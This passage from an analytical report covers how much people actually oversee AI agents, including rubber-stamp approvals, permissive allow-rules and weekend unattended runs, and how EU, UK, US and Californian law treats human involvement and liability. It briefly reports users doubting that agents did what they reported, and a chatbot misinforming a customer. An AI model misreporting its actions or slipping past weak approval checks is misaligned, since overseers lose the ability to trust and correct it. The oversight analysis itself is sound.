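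The change also affects how to interpret later figures. In the February study, automatic approval was evidence of a choice, because the user had to turn it on. A user who now runs Claude Code without approving anything may have accepted the default.

### What users believe they have allowed

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents were doing, yet 63% had doubted whether an agent was taking the actions it reported. Almost half of the interviewees described only a partial understanding or none. They could follow what they saw, such as changed files and logs, but were less sure how the agent decided when to ask permission or what happened to their data. One said you can't really see what an agent's sub-agents are doing.

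Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 69% said they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, which fits Anthropic's account of users who supervise without approving. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and they probably overstated how carefully they read.

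Many also had firm limits. For instance, 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it administrator rights. Such limits are hard to turn into settings that have the intended effect. Anthropic found that nearly half of active command-line users had written rules allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed anything run through a language such as Python. In practice, such a rule lets the agent run almost any command, even though the user might reasonably believe they had approved only one tool.

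People outside the software industry also find it hard to settle permissions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. One group approved every action individually. Another first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

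The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything one at a time. Participants felt well in control under every design. (A third group, in which a model decided which actions needed a person, approved 46%.)

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Almost everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many real travellers would be glad of it. Careless clicks also had no consequences in the simulation. But the result still weakens the idea that people control an agent because they wrote its rules. As Yan observes, "ask" records a preference without committing the person to any boundary. Driver surveys found a similar gap between being familiar with a system and understanding what it does.

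### What the AI Agent Index found

Coding agents usually have a user at the keyboard. For agents that companies deploy in their own work, the broadest source is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues. The Index documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025 and grades them by the five user roles, from operator at Level 1 to observer at Level 5. It draws on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, not on tests of how the agents behaved, so its levels show which roles a product supports, not how often people take each one. The Index excludes agents below Level 2, so it can't show how common low-autonomy agents are.

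A single product often covers several levels. ChatGPT Agent runs from Level 2 to Level 4, and Perplexity's ordinary search is at Level 2 while its Deep Research is at Level 5. The user may type both kinds of request into the same box, and Staufer and colleagues warn that people may not anticipate when a request will trigger real actions. Browser agents were mostly at Levels 4 and 5. Users of Perplexity's Comet can't easily steer the agent between sending a request and getting the result.

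The Index also describes a "design/deployment autonomy split" on enterprise platforms, where companies build their own agents. AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the project's short summary, says enterprise agents move from Levels 1 and 2 during design to Levels 3 to 5 when deployed. This is easy to misread as vendors promising a closely supervised agent and customers ending up with an independent one.

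The two ranges describe different pieces of software. Levels 1 and 2 apply to the AI assistant that an employee directs step by step to build the agent. Levels 3 to 5 apply to the finished agent, which may start when an email arrives or a database changes. In one of the Index's examples, Salesforce's design tool is at Level 1 and the agent it produces is at Level 3. Neither level measures what Salesforce promised about the agent, so the difference between them isn't evidence of a broken promise or of drift.

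### HubSpot: approval by default, background runs without it

HubSpot, which sells customer relations software, is a clearer case of drift because whether approval is needed can change for the same agent. According to Staufer and colleagues, whoever creates a HubSpot agent chooses whether its actions need approval, and by default they do. But an agent that starts automatically can run in a background workflow without approval, an arrangement the Index puts at Level 5.

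It takes little effort to set up an agent that runs without a person starting it each time. In an example from HubSpot's *Create and customize agents in the agent builder*, a company builds an agent that prepares a summary for colleagues after a sale. The company adds it to a workflow that starts whenever a deal closes, so 50 deals closed in a month set off 50 runs. HubSpot's *Run agents using workflows* gives a limit of 500 runs a day, and HubSpot says a workflow can also start from a Slack message. HubSpot's instructions cover costs and run limits but not approval.

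Everyone in this example followed the manual. The employee who connected the agent to an event probably saw it more as scheduling than as removing a safeguard. A salesperson could still truthfully say that HubSpot's agents require approval by default, even though a customer's record changed overnight without anyone approving it. The phrase "requires approval" now covers both agents that wait for approval and agents that run without it when an event triggers them. How much this matters depends on the task, since an internal summary hardly needs approval but a message to a customer might.

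Rework, which publishes guides to sales software, reports that since March 2026 administrators have been able to require review before an agent writes to a customer record, or exempt certain kinds of change from review.

Other vendors leave similar choices to the deployer but set different defaults, so whether a person approves an agent's actions can depend on the vendor if the deployer leaves the settings alone. GitHub lets a project's administrators remove a human approval that is on by default (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). A new HiveMQ agent carries out every action immediately unless someone configures it to ask first (*Set Human Oversight*).

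### The lender's agent on a weekday and at the weekend

The practical tests give the invented lender's agent three answers, depending on the decision and the day.

| | Refusal on a weekday | Refusal at the weekend | Grant on any day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it wait for approval? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the agent finish unattended? | No, the letter waits for the employee | Yes | Yes |
| What starts the agent? | The borrower's request | The borrower's request | The borrower's request |

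On weekdays, refusals stay at Level 4 on the scale of user roles, but the level doesn't show whether the employee would stop a bad refusal. Checking 200 refusals a day at ten seconds each takes about 33 minutes, and the paid testers' attention had collapsed well before their 200th prompt.

The lender could test whether the employee reads the refusals by adding an obviously wrong one to the queue, with a safeguard so that no letter goes out. Counting how many refusals the employee overturns would be less informative, because a count near zero could mean either that the employee isn't reading them or that the agent is usually right.

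Weekend refusals fit even Level 5 only if someone is there to read the log and use the off-switch. Unlike an experienced programmer who turns on automatic approval but watches the screen, the lender's employee has gone home and won't see the log until Monday, after the refusal letters have been sent.

If refusals were spread evenly over the week, the lender could report that a person approved about 71% of them, which is close to Anthropic's figure for human involvement on its API. That average would not show that no person approved the refusals made on Saturdays.

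## How legal texts define autonomy: broad scope and thresholds of human involvement

Most of the relevant rules apply to one product or one decision at a time, so the lender's average of 71% would not settle many legal questions. Legislators use autonomy in these rules for two main purposes. In some, it helps define which systems the law covers, and nearly every AI agent qualifies. In others, rights and duties depend on whether a person played a large enough part in a decision, and a court or regulator has to work out how large is enough. Whether a law covers an agent depends mostly on how the developer designed it. Whether a person was involved enough depends more on how people use the agent, so the ten-second approvals matter to that question.

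### Autonomy as a mark of scope

The EU's AI Act applies to an agent if it is an "AI system". *Article 3* defines this as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention.

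"Some degree" sets a low threshold. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the phrase excludes only systems designed to run entirely under manual control. A program that needs a person to enter every input is still independent enough if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly. The lender's agent would meet the threshold whether an employee checked every word it wrote or no employee was involved at all.

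Inference is the main feature that separates AI systems from ordinary software, and the Commission's examples show that autonomy contributes little. A chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules can play a whole game alone, yet the Commission lists it among systems that may fall outside the definition. An expert system that turns a person's typed answers into a recommendation can fall inside the definition, although it depends more on a person, who supplies the facts and decides what to do.

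A low threshold for autonomy is defensible in a definition of scope, because qualifying as an AI system has few consequences by itself. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The degree of autonomy matters later, when a provider (the Act's word for the developer) designs human oversight for a particular use.

The guidelines are less successful at explaining what autonomy means. The Commission links it to three different properties, which are independence from people, inference, and the ability to interact with the environment. Conventus Law's *EU*, a legal commentary, calls the definition opaque and complains that the guidelines "muddy the waters further". The confusion is mostly harmless for AI agents, since an agent that runs tools in a loop has all three properties.

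The wording comes from the OECD, which revised its definition of an AI system in 2023. The OECD states in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness, which reads as a general observation about AI systems. The EU moved this wording into the main definition, where the Commission treats autonomy as a necessary condition. Because almost anything can meet that condition, it doesn't distinguish one agent from another. The OECD's explanatory memorandum describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated a process to it. An agent can therefore have a great deal of autonomy in this sense while doing exactly the job its owner gave it.

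California's Civil Code has a similar definition, which covers an engineered or machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy". The OECD's sentence makes it fairly clear that the variation is between systems, although California's literal wording might also describe a single system whose autonomy rises and falls, like the lender's agent between Friday and Saturday. The definition can't be used to tell a closely supervised agent from an unsupervised one. It covers tools from search engines and social media algorithms to the most advanced models, according to *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a liability bill that uses the definition.

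### The stricter meaning in ISO/IEC 22989

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), an international standard for AI terminology, defines "autonomy" much more narrowly. A system is autonomous only if it can change its own goals or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. Every other system is "heteronomous", meaning that it works under some outside constraint. The standard describes six degrees of automation, from none to full, that closely resemble the levels of driving automation. It places autonomy above all six, so a fully automated system can complete its entire mission without help and still not be autonomous.

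The lender's agent is never autonomous in this sense. Automatic approval lets it finish more of its job alone, but the lender still chose the job. To qualify, the agent would have to be able to do something like switch from postponing payments to issuing new loans, without anyone assigning the change or being able to prevent it.

The Commission's guidelines cite ISO/IEC 22989 when they explain inference, but not when they explain autonomy. That was sensible, because the standard's definition would limit the law to systems that set their own goals, and almost nothing on sale does. But the difference could mislead buyers, because a vendor could truthfully describe its agent as "not autonomous" under the standard even if the agent easily meets the AI Act's autonomy condition. That statement would be of little use to a buyer unless the contract also specified what a person does before the agent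 acts.

### When a decision is "solely" automated

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a system's output is a recommendation if a human evaluates it, but becomes a decision if it takes effect automatically. The Commission associates decisions with a fully automated process and no human intervention. On this reading, the lender's weekend setting turns the agent's recommended refusals into decisions without any change to the model.

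The AI Act attaches no general duty to that change. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer by giving people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Verfassungsblog (2023) breaks this into three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and its effects must be serious enough.

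A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 22 therefore doesn't require a human in every decision, but a company needs one of these grounds to leave humans out.

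The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having someone press a button at the end. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a related problem in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA is a German credit information agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and sells the scores to banks. After a lender refused OQ a loan, OQ wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

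The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the referring German court's account of the facts, in which a low score led "in almost all cases" to refusal of the loan (judgment quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*). The judges thus looked at how much the score mattered in practice, and scoring could count as an automated decision even though a bank stood between the score and the customer.

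The judges also ruled this way because they saw "a risk of circumventing Article 22" if the score counted only as preparation, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision, so the customer could not enforce the article against either of them. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it. A lender therefore can't wait for a complaint before checking whether it has a legal ground.

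The CJEU did not define "strongly". Suppose the lender's employee lets 199 of 200 proposed refusals stand. If only the weight of the output matters, the refusals are solely automated, because the employee almost always accepts the agent's proposal. A low number of overturned refusals doesn't prove that the employee is inattentive, but under this reading of SCHUFA it would still be strong evidence for the borrower.

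On a different reading, an employee who opens each file and independently reaches the same conclusion as the agent has made a decision, however often the two agree. This is probably the better reading for review inside a single company. Otherwise, a careful reviewer's work would count for less as the agent became more accurate, an odd result for a rule that protects people from unreviewed decisions. SCHUFA also involved two companies and a risk that the article would bind neither. But this reading helps only if the employee actually examines the files.

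The EU's data protection authorities had already taken a similar position in guidelines they revised in 2018, which require oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are not binding, but companies have reason to follow them because the same authorities enforce the GDPR.

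The SCHUFA ruling may also apply to a vendor that calculates a hardship score on its own servers and sells it to many lenders, since that vendor would be in roughly SCHUFA's position. A vendor that only supplies software for the lender to run is less able to decide anything about a borrower, so the duty is more likely to stay with the lender.

The European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early compromise draft among member states had dropped the change. The Council, which represents the member states, announced its agreed position on the package in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October, but this is only a step in making the law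 and doesn't itself amend the GDPR.

### Britain and California describe the reviewer's part

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a version of the quality test into statute. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (the automated evaluation of a person from data about them). Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

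The Act also reduced the legal consequences of a decision counting as automated. For most personal data, a British company may take significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them and gives them a way to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records, which a hardship request may well include because people often fall behind on payments after an illness. The British lender would then have more reason to worry about whether the employee's ten-second review counts as enough human involvement.

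California's privacy regulator wrote the most specific test of the three. Its rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The technology does so if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For involvement to count, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
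- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

All three conditions must hold. A senior manager who could overturn any refusal but never looks at one fails the test, as does a junior employee who reads everything but has no power to disagree. The list improves on the word "meaningful" because an inspector can check each condition separately with training records, activity logs and job descriptions.

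Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions, which include lending, have until January 2027 to comply. But California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, so the rules might not apply to much of the data a lender holds. The test is useful here mainly as the clearest official statement of what a reviewer has to do.

### The American "electronic agent"

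American contract law has defined software agents since 1999. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that almost every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". A federal statute from 2000 has a similar definition and adds that the review or action must be absent when the program acts.

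These provisions are meant to make automated deals valid. Two companies' ordering systems can form a contract even if no employee at either company knew about it. The drafters needed to cover deals that nobody reviewed, so they had no reason to care how well a person reviewed them.

This threshold is almost the opposite of the European one. A person who glances at an order and clicks "accept" has probably reviewed it or acted on it, so the program was not acting as an electronic agent at that point. Under the GDPR, the same glance may not count as human involvement. The two thresholds are compatible because a seller who clicks without reading should still be bound by the sale, while a borrower who receives a refusal that no reviewer read has lost the protection that review was supposed to give.

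This definition matters most to the lender when the agent grants a request. If the agent agrees to move a payment date, the lender can't escape the agreement merely because no employee read the message. This is also true on weekdays, since employees don't approve the agent's grants then either.

### How the provider's intention enters the AI Act

The data protection tests depend heavily on what happens in practice, but much of the AI Act depends on what the provider intended. The Act's stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system's "intended purpose" usually determines whether it is high-risk. Article 3(12) defines this purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, promotional and sales material, public statements and technical documentation.

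This resembles the design-intent rule for driving automation, except that the AI Act expressly counts both sales material and instructions as evidence of purpose. A provider can't advertise an agent that "decides hardship cases" and then rely on a manual that calls it a drafting aid. But the Act doesn't rank these documents when they conflict, so a provider that keeps them consistent still has a lot of influence over the classification.

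The wording could affect whether the lender's agent counts as high-risk, even though the agent might do much the same thing however it is described. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's creditworthiness. If the vendor describes the agent as judging whether a borrower will be able to catch up on payments, that sounds close to the listed use. If the manual describes it as checking requests against the lender's rules for postponing payments, the case is less clear.

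Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they don't materially influence decisions, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But a listed system that profiles people always remains high-risk, and an agent that evaluates a borrower's finances from account data probably does profile them. Such an agent would therefore remain high-risk even if the provider argued that its recommendations are merely preparatory because an employee approves them.

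Under Article 25(1), a deployer takes on the provider's role if it changes the intended purpose of a system in a way that makes the system high-risk, substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one. If the vendor sold the agent only to send payment reminders and the lender began using it to assess loan applications, the lender would become the provider and would have to show that the system met the high-risk requirements.

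The weekend setting removes the employee from refusals but leaves the agent doing the same job, so it's unlikely by itself to make an ordinary system high-risk. If the agent is already high-risk and the manual requires approval, the lender has probably breached its duty as a deployer to follow the instructions. The lender becomes the provider only if the change is substantial enough, which is harder to argue if the vendor built the setting.

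*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments by the European Parliament and the Council, changed the rules in July 2026 for cases where another party becomes the provider of an AI system. The original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must help the new provider, including by telling it about known limitations and failure modes. This addresses Reed and colleagues' concern that firms using a model may never hear about its weaknesses. But the duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should change the system into a high-risk one. A vendor could therefore add one sentence to its manual and leave the lender with the provider's duties but without its help.

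The same amendments show how legislators can limit a provider's control over the label. Under Recital 7, the provider determines whether a component's purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. But a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, whatever the provider intended. Similarly, a new ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent covers systems intended for that use, as well as systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Outsiders can test for danger or a reproducible result, a kind of check that J3016 lacks.

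### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The amount of oversight must fit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy, so that level affects the oversight required even though it does not affect scope.

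Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, although two people normally have to confirm a match from remote biometric identification. A provider could comply by designing a system that lets staff monitor an agent and intervene, which is also the arrangement Anthropic prefers for coding agents. The deployer then has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

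The lender might fall short on support, because an employee with 200 refusals to approve may know how to overturn one but have no time to find the one that needs it. The vendor may also fall short, because Article 14 covers risks from foreseeable misuse as well as from intended use. Clicking through a long queue is highly foreseeable misuse, especially after a vendor has seen its customers' approval rates.

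Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 now starts on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender that bought its agent in 2026 and never updated it could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years, while Article 22 of the GDPR would apply from the first loan refusal.

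### Official guidance on agents from 2026

The European Commission considers existing definitions sufficient for AI agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it explains that "AI agent" has no legal definition and is not a separate category under the Act. An agent is typically an AI system built on a general-purpose model, so the rules for both apply. The model's level of autonomy and use of tools can also help determine whether it poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

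The 2026 amendments added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, in a list of codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems. It appears under emerging technologies "not covered by other codes". The list doesn't define the term or set a threshold, and mainly helps assessors state what they are qualified to inspect.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover Article 50, which has required providers since August 2026 to design systems so that people know when they are interacting with AI. Under the guidelines, an agent that manages correspondence or negotiates for someone should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will interact with a person, it should build the agent to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely,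 and a note in a manual isn't clear enough.

The Commission says the mere possibility of human intervention or review should not be used to avoid disclosure. An AI-written reply is exempt from the duty to disclose only if humans have "properly reviewed and sent" it as the main people communicating with the recipient. The lender's weekday review of its refusal letters is not good enough to meet that description.

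Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission explains what counts as proper review. Publishers must label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge, deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. "Cursory editorial approval" doesn't qualify. This passage doesn't govern the lender, because a private letter to a borrower is not a publication, but it is good evidence of how the Commission thinks about people who approve text without reading it.

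These guidelines are not binding, though the duty in Article 50 is, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, but according to the accompanying communication (European Commission, 2026), they apply only once the Commission has formally adopted them in all the EU's languages.

Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends approval checkpoints, warns about automation bias at those checkpoints, and suggests checking that human oversight continues to work. This addresses the lender's problem more directly than anything in the AI Act's definition, although a borrower couldn't sue over a failure to follow the framework.

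In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on the security of AI agents, which it described as systems that can plan and take autonomous actions affecting the real world. That description, like the AI Act's, identifies a kind of technology and sets no minimum for human involvement. NIST began an initiative on standards for agents the following month. Its standards and guidance are voluntary for private companies unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

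### Whether a ten-second approval counts

No text discussed here sets a minimum review time. Ten seconds could be enough if the agent refused a request because the loan had already been repaid and the screen showed the final balance. Most hardship requests need longer, because the employee must also read the borrower's explanation and consider whether the agent misunderstood it.

The table applies the main definitions to the lender's refusals, assuming in each row that the legal text covers the lender and its data.

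| Text | What matters | Weekday refusal, approved in ten seconds | Weekend refusal | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(1) | Inference and some independence by design | AI system | AI system | Binding |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Ability to change its own goals or domain | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Voluntary |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Weight of the output and quality of the review | Probably solely automated | Solely automated | Binding |
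| UK's 2025 Act | Meaningful human involvement | Probably solely automated | Solely automated | Binding |
| California's privacy rules | Understanding, analysis and authority | Probably no human involvement | No human involvement | Binding |
| US electronic agent | Any review or action by an individual | Probably not an electronic agent | Electronic agent | Binding |

The weekday answers under the data protection rules are "probably" because a court would want evidence of what the employee did. The lender's best argument would be that the screen shows a good summary, that the employee is experienced and that difficult cases get more time. An average of ten seconds could include a few five-minute reviews among many very quick ones. If the logs showed that the employee opened the full account in doubtful cases and sometimes overturned the refusal, those decisions might meet the threshold for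 human involvement. The rest would be hard to defend, because the agent's summary would repeat any mistake the agent had made.

The vendor's manual doesn't help much with this question, because Article 22 applies to how the lender reached a particular decision. The approval button isn't enough either, because it shows only that a person had the opportunity to stop the letter. The data protection tests require that the person was in a position to use that opportunity.

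A refusal would almost certainly be serious enough for Article 22, because it can lead to default, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Grants are easier to overlook, but they have a legal effect because they change when the borrower owes money, and no person ever reviews them. Few borrowers will complain about a grant, but the lender still needs a legal ground for deciding automatically. The most likely grounds are explicit consent and that automation is necessary for the contract, which is difficult to show if staff could handle the requests.

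For the weekday approvals to count as human involvement, the lender could give the employee fewer cases, the original documents and permission to disagree without justifying the delay. It could also let the agent grant simple requests and send every doubtful one to a person before proposing an answer, so that the employee judges it independently. The lender could hold weekend refusals until Monday. To send them at once, it needs a legal ground for automated decisions and a way for borrowers to reach someone who can change the result.

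## Who answers for harm when the definitions disagree

Suppose the lender's agent wrongly refuses to postpone a payment, and the borrower has to pay late fees. To recover that money, the borrower usually doesn't need to prove how autonomous the agent was. Courts mostly ask who controlled the agent, who was using it for their own benefit, and who could have prevented the harm.

In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant had a duty to take care and failed to take it, and that this failure caused the injury. Strict liability, which covers some defective products and dangerous animals, requires no proof of carelessness. An employer must pay for most harm that its staff cause in the course of their work, even if it supervised them properly. A judge can apply any of these rules without assigning the agent an autonomy level.

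The level may still be useful as evidence. A vendor that advertises that its agent can work unsupervised will struggle to argue later that it couldn't have foreseen a customer leaving the agent unsupervised. But the verdict against Tesla in the Benavides case showed that a label everyone accepts doesn't determine who pays.

### What California's AB 316 forbids

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from asserting in a civil case "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Neither the vendor nor the lender can therefore avoid liability there by arguing that the AI acted independently and no person was at fault.

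AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case and that defendants may still rebut it with evidence. Under the enacted text, defendants may also present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

If an agent deletes a customer's records, the vendor can't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own. The vendor can still argue that a disk failure had already destroyed the records, that no careful developer would have predicted the deletion, or that the customer had ignored the instructions and given the agent administrator rights.

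Arguing that nobody could have predicted an agent's behaviour is close to the forbidden argument that the agent acted autonomously, because unpredictable behaviour is roughly what many people mean by autonomy. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted an earlier analysis of the bill, which said defendants might argue that an AI "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". That goes further than the enacted text, which lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability. A company can probably argue that it took reasonable care against the risks it could foresee, but can't use the agent's independence as an excuse in itself.

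Supporters of the bill argued that whoever profits from AI should pay for the harm it causes. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored the bill, pointed out in its letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), that an AI has no bank account or liability insurance. If a company could blame the AI, an injured person would have nobody to recover damages from, and developers would have less reason to be careful. The Institute compared such a company to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't shift the blame to the dog. The comparison also shows that the bill is modest, because someone still has to prove the owner was negligent.

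TechNet, a technology industry group, feared that the bill would in effect impose strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also warned that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The fear of strict liability looks exaggerated, since the plaintiff's burden stays the same, but the worry about evidence was reasonable before the bill mentioned evidence. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, Senate amendments removed the opposition.

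Another industry group, Chamber of Progress, objected that the bill put "the cart before the horse" by restricting what defendants may argue before anyone had settled when plaintiffs may sue. That description is fairly accurate, but it is a weak reason to reject the bill, because legislators can rule out a bad excuse without first deciding every question about AI liability.

In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, a statement on the signing, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail". Its effect is unclear, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found no sign that anyone had used the defence in California and doubted that it would have succeeded. The more certain benefit is that companies can't spend years litigating the defence.

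### Air Canada's chatbot

Both committees illustrated the forbidden defence with a Canadian case, Moffatt v. Air Canada. In 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could book a full-fare flight and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required him to apply before the flight, so it refused him the discount.

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. According to the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this argument "in effect" made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". News reports attributed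 that description to the airline.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on the site, so it didn't matter how independently the chatbot had composed its answer.

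Air Canada also argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court rejected a similar argument from Google in June 2026. Google had defended its AI search summaries partly by arguing that users could check the information themselves. The court held Google liable and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

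Neither ruling binds courts in other countries, and the Canadian one doesn't bind other courts in Canada. Both also concern software that gave people wrong information, whereas an agent may take the wrong action. But the argument that people should check for themselves is even weaker for actions. Moffatt could have opened the link, but a borrower can't look inside the lender's system to see how the agent read their letter.

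### British regulators compare agents to employees

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces British consumer law. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), it tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks the law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the consumer statutes behind it are.

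On this approach, an agent's autonomy affects how much care the business should take but doesn't reduce its responsibility. The CMA wants a person to actively check that the agent is making correct decisions. For an agent that processes refunds, the CMA suggests that someone with suitable experience regularly review its exchanges with customers. This review could happen after the agent has made its decisions, so the business may have to answer for a decision that no employee saw in time to stop it.

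The CMA works with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission and the communications regulator, Ofcom, in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October 2026, the four regulators published a joint statement on personal AI agents, meaning agents that act for a consumer. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) introduces the statement as an outline of how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to these agents. In November, the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what the regulators expect of firms that bring these products to market. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) repeated that the same consumer protection rules apply to Muse as to any other product or service.

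The regulators have their own autonomy scale. According to the law firm Ashurst, the DRCF describes a five-level "spectrum of autonomy" from "tool" through "assistant", "operator" and "collaborator" to "autonomous actor", with the last two largely theoretical. (The "operator" here is the agent, whereas for Feng and colleagues it is the user.) But the CMA's rule about employees doesn't depend on the level, so a shop whose assistant misleads a customer can't defend itself by pointing to how much autonomy it gave the assistant.

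Financial regulators take a similar position. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms using agents keep their regulatory obligations, and so do their senior managers. Technology companies that supply agents could also fall within financial regulation as their systems become able to arrange borrowing for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). New Zealand's Commerce Commission also says that using AI does not shift "accountability and responsibility", as quoted in News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026).

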